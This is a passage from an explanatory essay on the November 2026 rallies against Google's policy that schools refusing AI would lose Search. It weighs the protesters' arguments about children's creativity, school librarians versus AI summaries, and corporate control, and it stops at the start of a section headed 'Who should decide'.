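# The arguments against Google's classroom AI at the November 2026 protests

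## Google's school search policy and the November 2026 protests

In November 2026, parents, students and educators rallied outside Google's offices in several US cities to protest against the company's plans for artificial intelligence in schools. The immediate cause was Google's announcement on 3 November that schools would soon have to switch on its services for pupils one by one, and that schools wanting no AI at all would have to do without Google Search. Later that day, Google clarified that schools could refuse its chatbot and keep Search. It did not offer them a version of Search without AI, and the rallies went ahead on 11 November.

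### How Google's AI reaches a pupil

The dispute concerns generative AI, which is software trained on large collections of human work to produce text, images or other material on request. Google's best-known generative AI product is Gemini, the name of both a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. Pupils can use the chatbot on its own or inside Google Classroom, the platform where teachers set assignments and share class materials.

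Google Search includes generative AI features such as AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above the ordinary results, and AI Mode, a conversational version of Search that takes follow-up questions. A pupil who has never opened Gemini can therefore still get an AI-written answer by typing a homework question into Google. LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* cites figures from the children's media group Common Sense Media that about three-quarters of American teens and tweens use or interact with such summaries, though that count includes searches at home as well as at school.

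Google's new policy covers only access through "managed" accounts, which a school district creates and controls for its pupils, according to Ross (2026), *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* Pupils often use these accounts on Chromebooks, inexpensive laptops that run Google's operating system, and the district's settings apply once they sign in. In New York City, every pupil's account comes with AI Mode and AI Overviews, according to *Tell Google* (2026), the call to the New York rally by the AI Moratorium Coalition (AIM), an alliance of parents and educators that wants a fixed-length pause on generative AI in schools. Anyone can suppress an AI answer by adding "-ai" to a query, but Eng (2026), in *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy*, found that Google provides no way to turn AI Overviews off permanently.

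### The announcement and the retreat

The dispute began in August, when Google turned on Gemini for pupils who use Google Classroom. Mir (2026) put their number at 150 million in *Google Forcing AI on Students Is BS*, a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. AP's *Google Will Cut Off Search Access For Students* (2026) says only "many". Districts had little time to prepare, and some pulled back. Chicago's public schools scrapped a plan to use Gemini in high school classrooms. In early September, New York City restricted the use of generative AI by pupils up to the eighth grade, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium.

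Chris Phillips, Google's vice president and general manager of education, announced new terms for schools at an online briefing on Monday 2 November and in a blog post the next morning, the day of the US midterm elections. The post, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026), presented them as a change in Google's "approach to school controls", alongside a teaching feature called Guided Learning. According to *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (Fingerlakes1.com, 2026), Gemini, Gemini Notebook (a companion tool), Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would all stay off for school-managed accounts until an administrator turned them on.

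This was an improvement on August for schools wary of chatbots, because Gemini would now stay off by default. But Google would provide Search only with its AI features included. Phillips told Monday's briefing that schools wanting AI off "have the choice to not have Search on at all". Ross writes that pupils who tried to search in such a district would see a message that the service was unavailable through their school account. Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Drive would still work, and the district could use another search engine after checking its AI features and privacy practices.

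By 3 November, the New York Times had reported that Google would turn off Search for schools that reject AI. Prominent critics objected quickly. New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was among those who accused Google of pressing schools to use AI, according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools*. Senator Bernie Sanders called the policy "extortion". Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of using a search monopoly to coerce schools. Melinda Person, president of New York State United Teachers, wrote that Google "doesn't get to hold school districts hostage". Lila Byock, founder of the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens, called the decision "bullying".

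Google responded the same day in a post on X. It acknowledged "concern about students using AI to shortcut schoolwork" and said "schools have told us they want control". "That's exactly why we are making these changes today", the company wrote, promising "more choice, more controls, and improved Search for learning". On the point in dispute, it said administrators could enable Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search independently. A school could therefore keep Search without Gemini, but AI Overviews and AI Mode would remain part of Search.

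The post was less clearly a retreat than most coverage suggested. Eng wrote that Google "retreated on the Gemini part", but Google told the technology site Ars Technica that the post clarified the policy and did not change it, according to Fingerlakes1.com. Google's version has some support. Phillips's remark at the briefing was about schools that wanted no AI of any kind, and those schools would still lose Search after the post. AP, in a report that ran on 4 November, likewise described tools that schools could turn on or off individually, and still concluded that a school opting out of AI altogether would lose Search. On this reading, Google never required schools to use Gemini in order to keep Search, but it let a great many people believe that it did and ruled this out only after the outcry.

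The ambiguity explains why reports from those two weeks seem to contradict one another. On 3 November, Jiang (2026) described an "on/off" switch for AI in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*. CNA's headline on 5 November, *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* (2026), sounds like a victory for the critics. Rogelberg's *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (2026), published on 6 November, and NPR's *Why is Google cutting off search from AI-free schools?* (2026), published on 13 November, both still had the original threat in their headlines. Mir did report that Google had backed down, but counted the off-by-default setting as one of the concessions, although it was part of the original announcement. Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "AI". Schools that refuse AI keep Search if the word means the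 Gemini chatbot, but lose it if the word also covers the summaries and conversational mode inside Search. Under that broader meaning, the alarming headlines were still accurate on 13 November.

Schools that turn Search on will be able to choose between two AI settings, according to Ross, who draws on press reports. One has AI Overviews and open-ended chat, and the other replaces the chat with Guided Learning, which takes pupils through a problem in steps. Google said it would make Guided Learning the default in schools so that pupils "don't get quick answers to schoolwork", and it planned to start with a limited US pilot later in November. The second setting limits the AI more, but it is still not AI-free search, which means Google Search with AI Overviews and AI Mode switched off for the whole school.

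The starting date is also uncertain. LA School Report gives January, and Ross gives early 2027. According to CNA, Google said it would introduce the controls worldwide, beginning in the United States, but had not yet set a date. At the time of the rallies, the protesters were therefore objecting to a plan, although the AI features in Search were already available to pupils.

### The rallies of 11 November

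The rallies took place on Veterans Day, when many American schools close, and the organisers urged parents to bring their children. Four Norms published the call, *No Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools Protest, November 11*, on a campaign website two days earlier. It listed eight organising groups: Illinois Families for Public Schools, the Distraction Free Schools Policy Project, Schools Beyond Screens, AIM, Comix Action, Turning Life On, the Massachusetts AI Action Network and OR Unplugged. Some of them campaign against classroom screens in general and have extended that campaign to AI.

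The organisers scheduled the first protest for 11 a.m. outside Google's building in Cambridge, Massachusetts. New York's was to follow at 3 p.m., then those in Portland, Oregon; Chicago; Boulder, Colorado; and the Venice district of Los Angeles. The Chicago protesters planned to gather in Mary Bartelme Park and then go to Google's office in the Fulton Market area. Parents, students and teachers planned to take part there, according to CBS News' *Protest against AI in schools, search block planned outside Google's Chicago office*.

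That makes six cities, the same number given in *Google employees protest AI in schools policy* (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026), a report for the public broadcaster NPR. *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* (Pak, 2026), an eyewitness account from New York, adds a seventh, Durham. Durham was most likely a late addition. The organisers had invited parents near any other Google office to write in and join the list, and a count based on the published list could easily have missed a rally that formed in the last two days.

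About fifty people came to the New York rally, outside Google's offices on Washington Street. The crowd was small for a city of New York's size, but it met the organisers' own standard: "Ten parents with signs is a story. Fifty is a movement." Pak, who openly sided with the protesters, listed several groups besides the national organisers, including the Alliance for Quality Education, Librarians Equal Equity, New York Communities for Change and Class Struggle Education Workers.

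Two politicians spoke, and both wanted regulation. Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, said that he had turned against educational technology once his own children started school. He is promoting the New York Focus Act, a bill to regulate screens and AI in classrooms. David Siffert, newly elected to the state assembly, was not worried about the threat to Search, arguing that schools could drop Google entirely and find another search service. Kelly Clancy of AIM said that Google's AI search had talked to her child like a flattering chatbot. Naomi and Ethan Sacks spoke for Comix Action, and a four-year-old took the microphone to say that she did not want AI to replace her school.

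Children carried signs reading "NO AI IN MY SCHOOL!" and "GOOGLE MAKES YOU STOOPID", with eyes drawn into the two Os. One man's sign quoted Mamdani: "No corporation should have the power to dictate how we teach our children." Members of Class Struggle Education Workers also criticised the teachers' unions, carrying a placard calling on the city's union, the United Federation of Teachers, to stop collaborating with "AI-tycoons". They had a new example from that morning, when Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers publicised an agreement under which the AI company Anthropic accepted the two unions' privacy standards.

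### What the protesters claimed and demanded

The organisers' main charge was that Google was using schools' dependence on Search to force AI on them, which *Tell Google* called blackmail. They said that the products harm children, and pointed to Emma v. Google, a lawsuit that a family had filed days earlier over a 13-year-old's mental health crisis. They saw no evidence that Chromebooks, Classroom or Gemini had improved learning, and said that AI teaching tools are full of errors and that schools' technology puts pupils under surveillance. New York's organisers also said that the large data centres behind AI pollute air and water and speed up global warming, harming the same children's future. Artists and librarians in the movement argued that AI weakens children's imagination and that AI search is a poor substitute for a school librarian.

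The protesters wanted Google to provide AI-free search for schools. More than 550 Google employees backed this request in a petition, Carrillo and Schmitz reported on 21 November. The national call was an appeal to school boards and elected officials to stop giving technology companies more say in public schools than "the people who know our kids best". It made no direct demands of Google.

Local groups had more specific aims. AIM wanted a moratorium in New York, and Pak urged readers to press Mamdani to cancel the city's planned high school AI pilots, several of them funded by Google, according to *Tell Google*. In Chicago, at least eleven winners of the recent school board election had signed a pledge to support a three-year moratorium on generative AI. One re-elected member, Karen Zaccor, told Eng that she was working with parents' groups to draft a resolution on AI, screen time and privacy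 to bring before the board in the coming months.

Not all of these demands depend on Google's answer. If the company offered AI-free search, it would meet the request that its own employees had joined, and districts could keep using Search without the AI. AIM would still want its moratorium, because that would also cover chatbots and tutoring programs from other companies. A school system willing to do without Google could adopt Siffert's proposal without any concession from the company.

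## The argument that AI weakens children's imagination and creativity

The protesters argued that children learn to think and invent by doing it, and that they lose the practice when software gives them finished answers. The Chicago organisers made this argument most directly in their call to the rally, Action Network's *No to Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools*. They wrote that instant answers short-circuit "the valuable, strenuous tasks of thinking, discovering and creating", which they considered the core of learning. They gave the point one sentence, and most of the call was about mental health, personal data and corporate power.

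### Comix Action and the children

In New York, Comix Action, a group of the city's comics creators, made the artists' case. Pak, who writes comics for Marvel and other publishers, announced in December 2025 in *GASTON #1 hits comic shops this March* that he had joined the new group, which he said was formed "against authoritarianism and for community action". It did not begin as a campaign about AI. Its members folded and handed out home-made magazines, gave out whistles to help New Yorkers protect their neighbours from immigration officers, and invited people to decorate grocery bags for isolated older residents of Chinatown. Pak also wrote the eyewitness report on the New York rally, so that report comes from a member of one of the organising groups.

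Pak spoke for Comix Action at an earlier AIM rally, at City Hall in June 2026. That same week, ArtDependence's *NYC Artists, Writers, and Creatives call for a Moratorium on AI* (2026) publicised an artists' letter to Mayor Mamdani. In a clip shared on his website in *PREDATOR VS. PLANET OF THE APES #3 and FANTASTIC FOUR FIRST FOES* (Pak, 2026), he objects to adults who treat children as worthless and replace their "own cognition" and joy with "trash". Naomi and Ethan Sacks spoke for the group on 11 November. Pak's speech indicates what Comix Action thinks, but it should not be taken as evidence of what they said.

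Pak's complaint about cognition is close to the Chicago organisers' point. His complaint about joy is different, and in one way easier to defend, because a child who enjoys making up monsters loses something when a machine makes them up for her, even if her imagination turns out as strong as anyone's. Pak also seems to have had the child's confidence in mind. If an adult offers her a machine's drawing in place of her own, she may think hers was not worth making. Comics creators stand to lose work to image generators, so their account of what children need would be more persuasive if people without that stake supported it.

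The children's reported slogans were blunter, and neither mentions imagination. "GOOGLE MAKES YOU STOOPID" is the closer of the two to this argument, since it at least concerns the product's effect on the mind. The other, "NO AI IN MY SCHOOL!", was spoken by a cartoon mouse on one sign, according to Pak. A photograph published by Seminera (2026) in *Google warned school districts about disabling AI mode for its search engine* shows students standing with adults in the rain outside Google's building in Chicago. The organisers had asked parents to bring their children and a sign, so the signs are weak evidence of what pupils in general think.

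### The argument step by step

None of this amounts to a full argument. To test the claim fairly, one has to add the steps that the speakers left out:

1. Imagination grows with practice. The Chicago organisers implied this when they called creating a strenuous task and put it at the core of learning, but they did not say it outright.
2. A finished answer removes the occasion to practise. The Chicago organisers did say this, and it is what they meant by "short-circuits".
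3. A child has no earlier skill to fall back on, as an adult does. This step is an addition, although Pak's remark about replacing children's "own cognition" points towards it.
4. A child can hardly avoid AI when it is part of the search engine she uses at school. Organisers in both Chicago and New York said this.

If all four are true, AI in school search will tend to leave children with weaker imaginations than they would otherwise have had.

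The step about earlier skill explains why someone might object to AI in a primary school but not in an office. Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool, and adults do it all the time. An illustrator who lets software fill in a background has already drawn hundreds of them, so she can judge the result and redraw it by hand if it's bad. Her skill might get rusty, but a ten-year-old who does the same may never have drawn a background and might never learn how.

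However, this step in the argument is most plausible for the youngest pupils and gets weaker with every year of school. A ten-year-old has already spent several years drawing, pretending and telling stories, and a seventeen-year-old has spent many more.

The claim that children can hardly avoid AI in Search has better support. Chicago and New York had both pulled back from AI in class, but Action Network and *Tell Google* pointed out that AI Mode and AI Overviews were still part of every pupil's Google account. Adding "-ai" to a query helps only if a child knows about it, remembers it each time and wants to use it. Under Google's new policy, a school could keep pupils away from these features by leaving Search off altogether. But NPR reported that even campaigners for less classroom technology expected losing Google to be a problem for teachers.

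Even if all four steps hold, the argument also assumes that ready-made answers replace a large share of the inventing a child would have done, and that she doesn't make up for it elsewhere. A child who takes one such answer a week and spends her evenings drawing has lost almost nothing. The protesters offered no figures on this, and only experiments on creativity and learning could settle it.

### An example: inventing a comic-book creature

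Suppose a teacher asks a ten-year-old to invent a creature for a one-page comic, draw it and explain how it survives.

With only paper, she starts from what she knows, which is probably a dragon. She realizes that half the class will draw a dragon, so she rubs out the wings and puts it underground. It cannot see there, so she gives it long whiskers to feel its way. The legs come out too short, and she doesn't want to start again, so she decides that it rolls. By the time she finishes, she has made about a dozen decisions, several of them to get around problems she had created herself.

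The short legs matter because the idea of rolling came from drawing them. In *Does AI Squander the Magic of Making Comics in the Classroom?*, Camden and Zullo (2024), English professors who have taught comics for many years, borrow another scholar's description of working with the hands as a "way of thinking". On their view, a child who draws a creature is still working out what it is.

If she uses an ordinary search engine, without AI, she still does all the inventing. When she gets stuck on how the creature finds its food, she types "animals that live in the dark", opens two or three results, and comes across the star-nosed mole, which hunts with a ring of fleshy tentacles around its nose. She wasn't looking for tentacles, so she has to decide whether she wants them, and then how an animal with a nose like that could roll without hurting itself. The creature is probably better because she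 found a new fact and a new problem to solve.

The effect of an AI answer depends on what she asks for. If she types the same query and an AI Overview appears above the links, she reads a few lines about some animals, possibly including the mole, and how each copes with the dark. She will probably open fewer pages, and she is less likely to come across something odd, but she still has to invent a creature from what she reads.

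Suppose instead that she types "invent an underground creature for my comic" into AI Mode or Gemini. Within seconds she has a name, powers, a weakness and a history. She changes the name, copies out the rest and draws the creature. The drawing is her own work, but she has skipped nearly all the decisions she had to make with the paper. If she also asks an image generator for the picture, she only has to choose a version she likes and hand it in.

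### Objections and replies

The girl could have used the chatbot differently. Many children freeze in front of an empty page, and a child who asks for three odd places where an animal might live, rejects two and builds on the third is practising her imagination with help. The argument about finished answers does not apply here, because the chatbot did not give her one. Google could add that Guided Learning would give this kind of help, since it might ask the girl where her creature lives and let her answer.

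The protesters can reply that children in a hurry will not ask for prompts when they can ask for the finished work. Both Action Network and *Tell Google* quoted an account of a test by Common Sense Media in which Search's AI features completed children's homework every time. Google had acknowledged the concern that pupils use AI as a shortcut. But the test concerned the product that pupils already had, and much of this reply fails if Guided Learning works as described. The objection therefore succeeds against the broad claim that AI as such weakens imagination, but it does not answer the narrower complaint about software that completes the assignment on request. It also does not show that a child needs AI for a prompt, since a teacher, a classmate or a pack of picture cards can provide one.

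Another objection is that adults had similar fears about earlier technologies. Many expected calculators to ruin children's arithmetic and television to make them passive, but children kept inventing games and stories, so the fear about AI could also be mistaken.

The protesters have a good answer to the comparison with calculators. Schools commonly teach arithmetic by hand first and introduce calculators once pupils can tell a sensible result from a silly one, as the argument's step about earlier skill would recommend. Pupils using a calculator also still have to work out which calculation a problem requires, whereas a chatbot can do the whole problem. Television is in some ways the closer comparison because it gives children finished stories, but it does not do their assignments.

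The protesters' answer about calculators, however, is an argument for waiting until a child has the skill. It fits a restriction up to the eighth grade, like New York's, much better than a moratorium that also covers high schools. AIM and its allies also opposed the city's high school pilots. To support that position, they need a different argument, or evidence that shortcuts still do lasting damage at sixteen.

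There is also a case for AI in the classroom. Camden and Zullo describe meeting a creative writing professor whose students made comics by pairing AI-generated images with typed text. When they asked what the point was, he answered, "Hey, this isn't an art class!" His answer has some merit, because every lesson leaves some things out in order to practise others. A student who writes well but draws badly could use AI to finish a comic that she would otherwise abandon.

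Camden and Zullo reply that making comics has always been about joining mind and body. Taken strictly, that would also count against typing the text, which schools accepted long ago. A better reply is that the pictures in a comic tell part of the story. Whether the creature looks frightened or hungry is a decision about the plot, so a student who leaves it to an image generator gives up some of the writing as well as the art. The professor could still use his method in a lesson on, say, dialogue, but he should know what his students are giving up. It is unclear whether the same holds for a ten-year-old. Camden and Zullo draw on psychoanalysis and their own teaching, and do not test the question by experiment.

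### Search summaries, chatbots and image generators

The objection most damaging to the rallies' immediate cause is that AI Overviews summarise facts and do not draw monsters or write stories. The 11 November dispute was about Search, and in the example the Overview limited the girl's imagination no more than a good encyclopedia entry would have.

The protesters could still appeal to "discovering", the middle word of the Chicago organisers' phrase. Looking through several pages, deciding which to trust and noticing unexpected things are also skills, and a summary at the top of the page gives a child less reason to use them. This is a sensible worry about research skills, but it bears on imagination only indirectly, through the odd facts a child might have found and used.

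AI Mode is harder for Google to defend on these grounds because a child can ask it to invent something as easily as ask it for a fact. The Chicago organisers had reason to describe it as Gemini by another route. How much this matters in future depends on whether a school keeps open-ended chat, which is much like a chatbot inside the search engine, or accepts Guided Learning instead.

The argument is most convincing against tools that make the finished work. Google's Gemini Storybook, for example, produces personalised, illustrated stories and reads them aloud. The Society of Children's Book Writers and Illustrators (SCBWI) publicised criticism of Storybook by its executive director, Sarah Baker, who found racial bias, unsafe images, poor quality and "a total disregard for everything we know about child development". Google could in principle fix the bias and the images, but the complaint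 about child development would remain, because a flawless Storybook would leave a child with even less reason to write and draw her own story. However, much depends on who uses it. When a parent uses it to make a bedtime story, it does not replace an exercise set by a teacher, and the child would have listened to someone else's story anyway.

The creativity argument therefore fits awkwardly with the protesters' demand for AI-free search. Google had already agreed that schools could refuse Gemini and keep Search, so a school worried about chatbots writing pupils' stories could refuse Gemini without needing AI-free search. The argument supports AI-free search mainly because of AI Mode, and only where schools leave open-ended chat on. It supports a moratorium more directly, at least in the lower grades, because a moratorium would also stop the ten-year-old from getting her creature from another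 company's chatbot in class.

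## The argument for school librarians over AI search

The worry that AI summaries weaken research skills is also an argument for school librarians, because teaching those skills is part of their job. A group that campaigns for librarians took part in the New York rally, but there is almost no record of what it said there. Pak lists "Librarians Equal Equity" among the groups present but does not quote anyone from it. He most likely meant Librarians = Literacy, a New York parents' campaign whose founders read its name aloud as "Librarians Equal Literacy". Equity is one of the campaign's main themes.

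### The campaign for librarians

Jenny Fox, a children's book editor and author who co-founded the group, became concerned when her sons' elementary school in Brooklyn lost its librarian. In written testimony on state school funding, Fox recalled that the books remained, but the children stopped visiting the library and no longer had lessons in research and media literacy. The books ended up behind tarps and shower curtains so that nobody would take them.

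The group wants every public school in the city to have a working library and a certified librarian, meaning someone with a master's degree in library science. It also wants Foundation Aid, a form of state school funding, to pay for them. In April 2025 it rallied at City Hall for the "Librarians Count" bill, which the City Council later passed. The bill requires the Education Department to publish yearly figures on librarians and library access.

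Fox's testimony does not mention AI, and neither do the group's social media posts up to spring 2025, although one of them said that fact-checking was "more important than ever" (Librarians = Literacy, 2025). Campaigners for a moratorium have tended to leave librarians out. The AIM Coalition's *AI Moratorium Coalition Rejects DOE Inadequate AI Guidance* (2026), a response to the city's rules on AI, names nine member groups, none of which represents librarians. An earlier memo to Mayor Mamdani's transition team, NYC-DSA Tech Action's *Moratorium on Generative AI in NYC Public Schools*, suggested that the money schools spend on educational technology would be better spent on childcare, smaller classes and building repairs, but did not propose spending it on librarians.

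A month after the rallies, Nielsen (2026) made the argument more fully in *Schools Are Fighting Google Over AI. Where Are the School Librarians?* She draws on her time as a school librarian to argue that pupils need someone to teach them to search, evaluate sources and cite what they use. Her article and other librarians' accounts of their work supply most of what the rally reports lack.

### What a school librarian does

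A librarian usually starts by finding out what the pupil needs. Librarians call this the reference interview, and it matters because people often ask for a broad topic when they have a narrow question. On WNYC's *Advocating for More School Librarians*, a radio phone-in with Fox, a librarian called Nina described doing something similar for reluctant readers. A teacher would send her a pupil who could find nothing to read, and 15 minutes later the pupil would leave with a list of books. Christina, who works at a large high school in south Brooklyn, said she spends some days one-to-one with pupils who have specific questions about a research project.

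The librarian also chooses the sources. She buys books and databases for a particular school, so a twelve-year-old who asks about cells can get something they can read. Fox told WNYC that certified librarians are the only people in the building trained to put together such a collection.

The rest of the job is teaching. Elementary school librarians in New York City have twenty 45-minute teaching periods a week, tied to a set curriculum in information literacy, according to the UFT's *FAQ on School Library Media Specialist Roles and Responsibilities*. Nina taught middle school pupils to turn a question into a plan for finding information, and then to judge what they found. *School librarians still matter in the age of AI* (Lance and Gerrity, 2026) describes the work of Lisa Manganello, a high school librarian in New Jersey who teaches "lateral reading". Her pupils learn to leave an unfamiliar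 web page and see what other sources say about it, instead of judging the page by how trustworthy it looks.

AI Overviews do part of the second job, because they draw on web pages and cite them. But they work from whatever the pupil typed, and she can read one without learning how to choose a source.

### One homework question by both routes

Suppose a teacher asks a seventh-grader to use two sources to find out whether every cell in her body has mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy.

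A student whose teacher has asked whether every cell has mitochondria types only "mitochondria" into Google. *A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026) reports that this search brings up an AI Overview with a diagram and a few key functions, citing Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica. This is a reasonable introduction, but it doesn't answer the teacher's question. If she is in a hurry, she may copy the functions and list the two sources without opening either. If she types the whole question instead, she will probably learn at once that mature red blood cells have no mitochondria. Assuming the summary is accurate, she can then finish the assignment in about a minute.

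A student asks the school librarian for "something about mitochondria". The librarian asks what the teacher wants to know, and the student shows her the question on the assignment sheet, which is whether every cell has mitochondria. When the librarian invites her to guess, she says yes, because every cell needs energy. The librarian then finds her a middle-school biology book, which says that mitochondria are in every cell, and an encyclopaedia entry, which says "nearly every". To find out which is right, the student looks for an exception and learns that red blood cells have no mitochondria and are full of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. After about fifteen minutes, she has the same answer that Google would have given her, but she has also found a mistake in a printed book and knows how she found it.

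If the teacher only wanted her to know about red blood cells, the AI Overview was better because it was quicker. But the request for two sources suggests that the assignment was meant to teach research, and the librarian's route was better for that. So the case for librarians doesn't depend on AI summaries being wrong.

It is less clear that only a person can do what the librarian did. Google's Guided Learning, for example, might ask the girl for her guess or show her two sources that disagree. The librarian still has some advantages. She may know the teacher and what he expects, or remember that the last book she lent this girl was too hard. But these depend on her having time for each pupil.

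### How many schools have a librarian

Most pupils in New York City can't count on even fifteen minutes with a librarian. The Education Department counted 273 full-time and 12 part-time librarians across 1,614 schools in its first report under the new law, published in December 2025, according to Chalkbeat's *Less than 15% of NYC schools have a full-time librarian. Does yours?* (2026). Only 1,016 of the schools had a library. By June 2026 the city had 287 full-time and 14 part-time librarians, according to Hoodline's *Most NYC Schools Are Flying Blind Without Librarians, City Data Show* (2026), an AI-assisted rewrite of a report by the news site Gothamist. Fox told WNYC that there were 1,500 in 2005, so the city has lost about four-fifths of its librarians since then.

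AIM's March statement puts the number of pupils at 900,000, an average of about 3,100 for each full-time librarian. One fifteen-minute consultation with each pupil would take a librarian nearly three-quarters of a school year of 180 six-hour days. An AI Overview is available to all 900,000 whenever they search. Individual talks with a librarian are therefore not a realistic alternative for most pupils at present staffing levels, although a librarian can teach source-checking to a whole class at once.

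New York State requires more than the city provides, though accounts of the rule differ. In *Stop shelving school libraries*, a column for the city teachers' union, Singler writes that state law requires a library in every school and a certified librarian in every secondary school, but that "enforcement has been lax". Chalkbeat reports that secondary schools with more than 700 pupils must have a full-time certified librarian. Both could be right if smaller secondary schools can meet the rule with a part-time librarian. Fox, who wondered how a library was supposed to run itself, told WNYC that elementary schools must have a library but not a librarian.

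The citywide total therefore exaggerates how far New York falls short of the law, because it includes elementary schools that are not required to employ a librarian. Compliance looks better in large schools, where over two-thirds of those with more than 700 pupils listed a librarian in the budgets Chalkbeat examined in 2023. It looks much worse in the middle grades. State law entitles seventh- and eighth-graders to at least one period of library instruction a week, but an analysis by Librarians = Literacy found that only about 20% of the city's K-8 and junior high schools had a full-time librarian. One librarian told Chalkbeat that she was teaching four library classes in a school with about 60 classes in those two grades.

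A librarian on the staff doesn't guarantee much help either. The same woman said her library was closed for testing for nearly all of April and May, so she spent most of that time in the teachers' cafeteria and sometimes took a cart of books around the school. A caller to WNYC described libraries in poorer neighbourhoods with almost no books, where the librarian did little except keep order. A fair comparison with AI search has to include these libraries as well as the one in the mitochondria example.

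The closest recent national figure comes from a December 2024 federal survey, which Lance and Gerrity report. In 57% of public schools, a librarian, media specialist or computer teacher taught digital literacy in a library, media centre or media lab. The share was 68% in elementary schools but 32% in high schools, where pupils do more independent research. These figures don't show how many schools have a librarian, since some schools outside the 57% may have one who doesn't teach digital literacy, and some within it may have only a computer teacher. In Chicago, 80% of public schools had no librarian when Fox spoke to WNYC.

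### What the studies of school libraries can show

Fox's testimony cites more than sixty studies from thirty-four states that link strong school libraries to higher test scores, graduation rates and readiness for college. She also says that library programs helped historically underserved pupils most. Her sources include two articles by Keith Curry Lance, who wrote the 2026 article with Gerrity. That article relies on a review Lance co-wrote in 2018, which found that certified librarians are "positively associated with student success". Campaigners seem to know the studies largely through summaries by Lance, who is an advocate for school librarians.

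"Positively associated" means that schools with librarians tend to do better, not that the librarians are the reason. If librarians are more common in schools whose pupils already have advantages, those schools would have higher scores even if the librarians had no effect. The federal survey found a similar pattern in digital literacy teaching. Specialists taught it in 59% of schools with less poverty but 47% of those with more, and in 65% of schools where under a quarter of pupils were students of color but 45% of those where at least three-quarters were.

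Studies that adjust for poverty are more convincing than raw comparisons, but adjusting for a principal who cares about reading, or for parents who raise money, is harder. Fox told WNYC that parent-teacher associations pay for some of the city's librarians, and parents who can pay for a librarian can probably pay for tutors too.

Chalkbeat mentions a study that associated a loss of librarians with lower reading scores. Nina told WNYC that after her suburban district began cutting librarians, the high school's teachers complained that pupils no longer had research skills. Some years later, she was teaching community college students many of the lessons she used to teach in high school. Her account plausibly describes how losing librarians might harm pupils, but a district that cuts librarians is usually short of money and may be cutting other things that help pupils read.

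Neither Fox nor Chalkbeat says how large the differences are, so their readers can't tell whether a librarian adds a week of progress or a year. The research in the 2018 review also predates AI Overviews and AI Mode. At best it can show that a school does better with a librarian than without one, and a school could have both a librarian and AI search.

### Would AI-free search help?

Nielsen's experience suggests that search without AI would not solve the research problem. Long before AI summaries, her pupils handed in projects whose only bibliography entry was "Google". She would send them back to find the page they had used and check where its information came from. Some of that information was "completely bogus". She thinks some ordinary search results were as sloppy as today's AI summaries, and asks why people didn't worry about the problem until AI came along.

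New York's schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, has defended basic search as a chance for pupils to do their own research, evaluate sources and draw their own conclusions. Nielsen replies, "It can be, if we teach them how." Fewer than one in five of Samuels's schools employ a librarian who could do so. Classroom teachers can teach these skills too, but Lance and Gerrity point out that this adds to their work when they already have a core subject to cover. By late November, Los Angeles was using a third-party filter to block AI Overviews on pupils' devices. Pupils there now see the list of links first, but they still have to learn which ones to trust.

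The protesters can reply that a list of links at least gives a pupil something to practise on. Altavena likewise writes that AI Overviews might be an obstacle to curiosity. A pupil who has had a few lessons in comparing sources would get more use out of those lessons without the summary. This is a fair argument for AI-free search in a school with a librarian, or with teachers who do that work. In a school with neither, a pupil who loses the AI Overview may copy from the first link.

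For those schools, the argument mainly supports hiring. New York would need more than 1,300 additional librarians to have one in every school, which would bring the total only slightly above the 2005 figure. Fox thinks people will train for the job if the city creates the posts. A caller whose daughter had wanted to be a librarian was less optimistic, because the salary would not have covered the student loans. Google can't fix these problems by changing its settings, and the city could start on them without Google's agreement.

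### Librarians who want to teach AI

Librarians disagree about AI. At the American Library Association's annual conference in Chicago in June 2026, a panel discussed whether libraries could stay out of it. American Libraries' *Exercising Agency with AI* (2026) reports that Michael Hanegan, who runs a centre on the future of learning and work, knew of librarians who were thinking of ignoring AI completely. He told them that "disengagement from AI guarantees your vulnerability" and that the people they served would be harmed without their guidance. Marshall Breeding, who edits a guide to library technology, thought the spread of AI was inevitable but wanted librarians to push suppliers to keep it optional, which is close to what the protesters wanted from Google. Brandy McNeil of the New York Public Library said every library needs guidelines on AI, whether or not it adopts the technology.

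The panel was about libraries in general. For school libraries, ALA (2025) announced a guide that applies its school division's standards to AI. It covers using AI for brainstorming, proofreading and research, and explains how to teach pupils to cite AI-generated text. *School Librarians Should Approach ChatGPT with Caution*, an opinion piece in School Library Journal, accepts that librarians can't ignore the chatbot but objects to using it for the duties of a trained librarian. The magazine also published the more enthusiastic *Librarians Can Play a Key Role Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Schools*. These sources can't show how many librarians hold each view, but a librarian can welcome AI in her lessons and still think it would be a poor replacement for her.

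Manganello's school introduced librarian-led AI training for everyone in 2024. She told Lance and Gerrity that AI had not changed her job much, because librarians had spent twenty years teaching pupils to "locate, select, and use information". A librarian who shares her view might ask a class to open both pages cited in the mitochondria Overview and look for anything the summary left out or got wrong.

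Such a lesson would be difficult under AIM's moratorium. The campaigners' memo proposed a two-year pause that would cover AI products pupils already use, with no exception for lessons on how to check them. A librarian could still hand out printed AI answers for pupils to correct, but the pupils could not try their own questions on the software in class.

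## The argument against corporate control of classrooms

The protesters' broadest argument was that Google should not be the one to choose between librarians who want to teach with AI and parents who want a moratorium. On Action Network, the Chicago organisers asked why technology companies should have more say over public schools than "educators, families and school boards", and answered that they shouldn't. This argument does not depend on AI being bad for children. A mother who admires Guided Learning could still object if Google, rather than her school board, decided that her son's school must have it.

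### Who should decide

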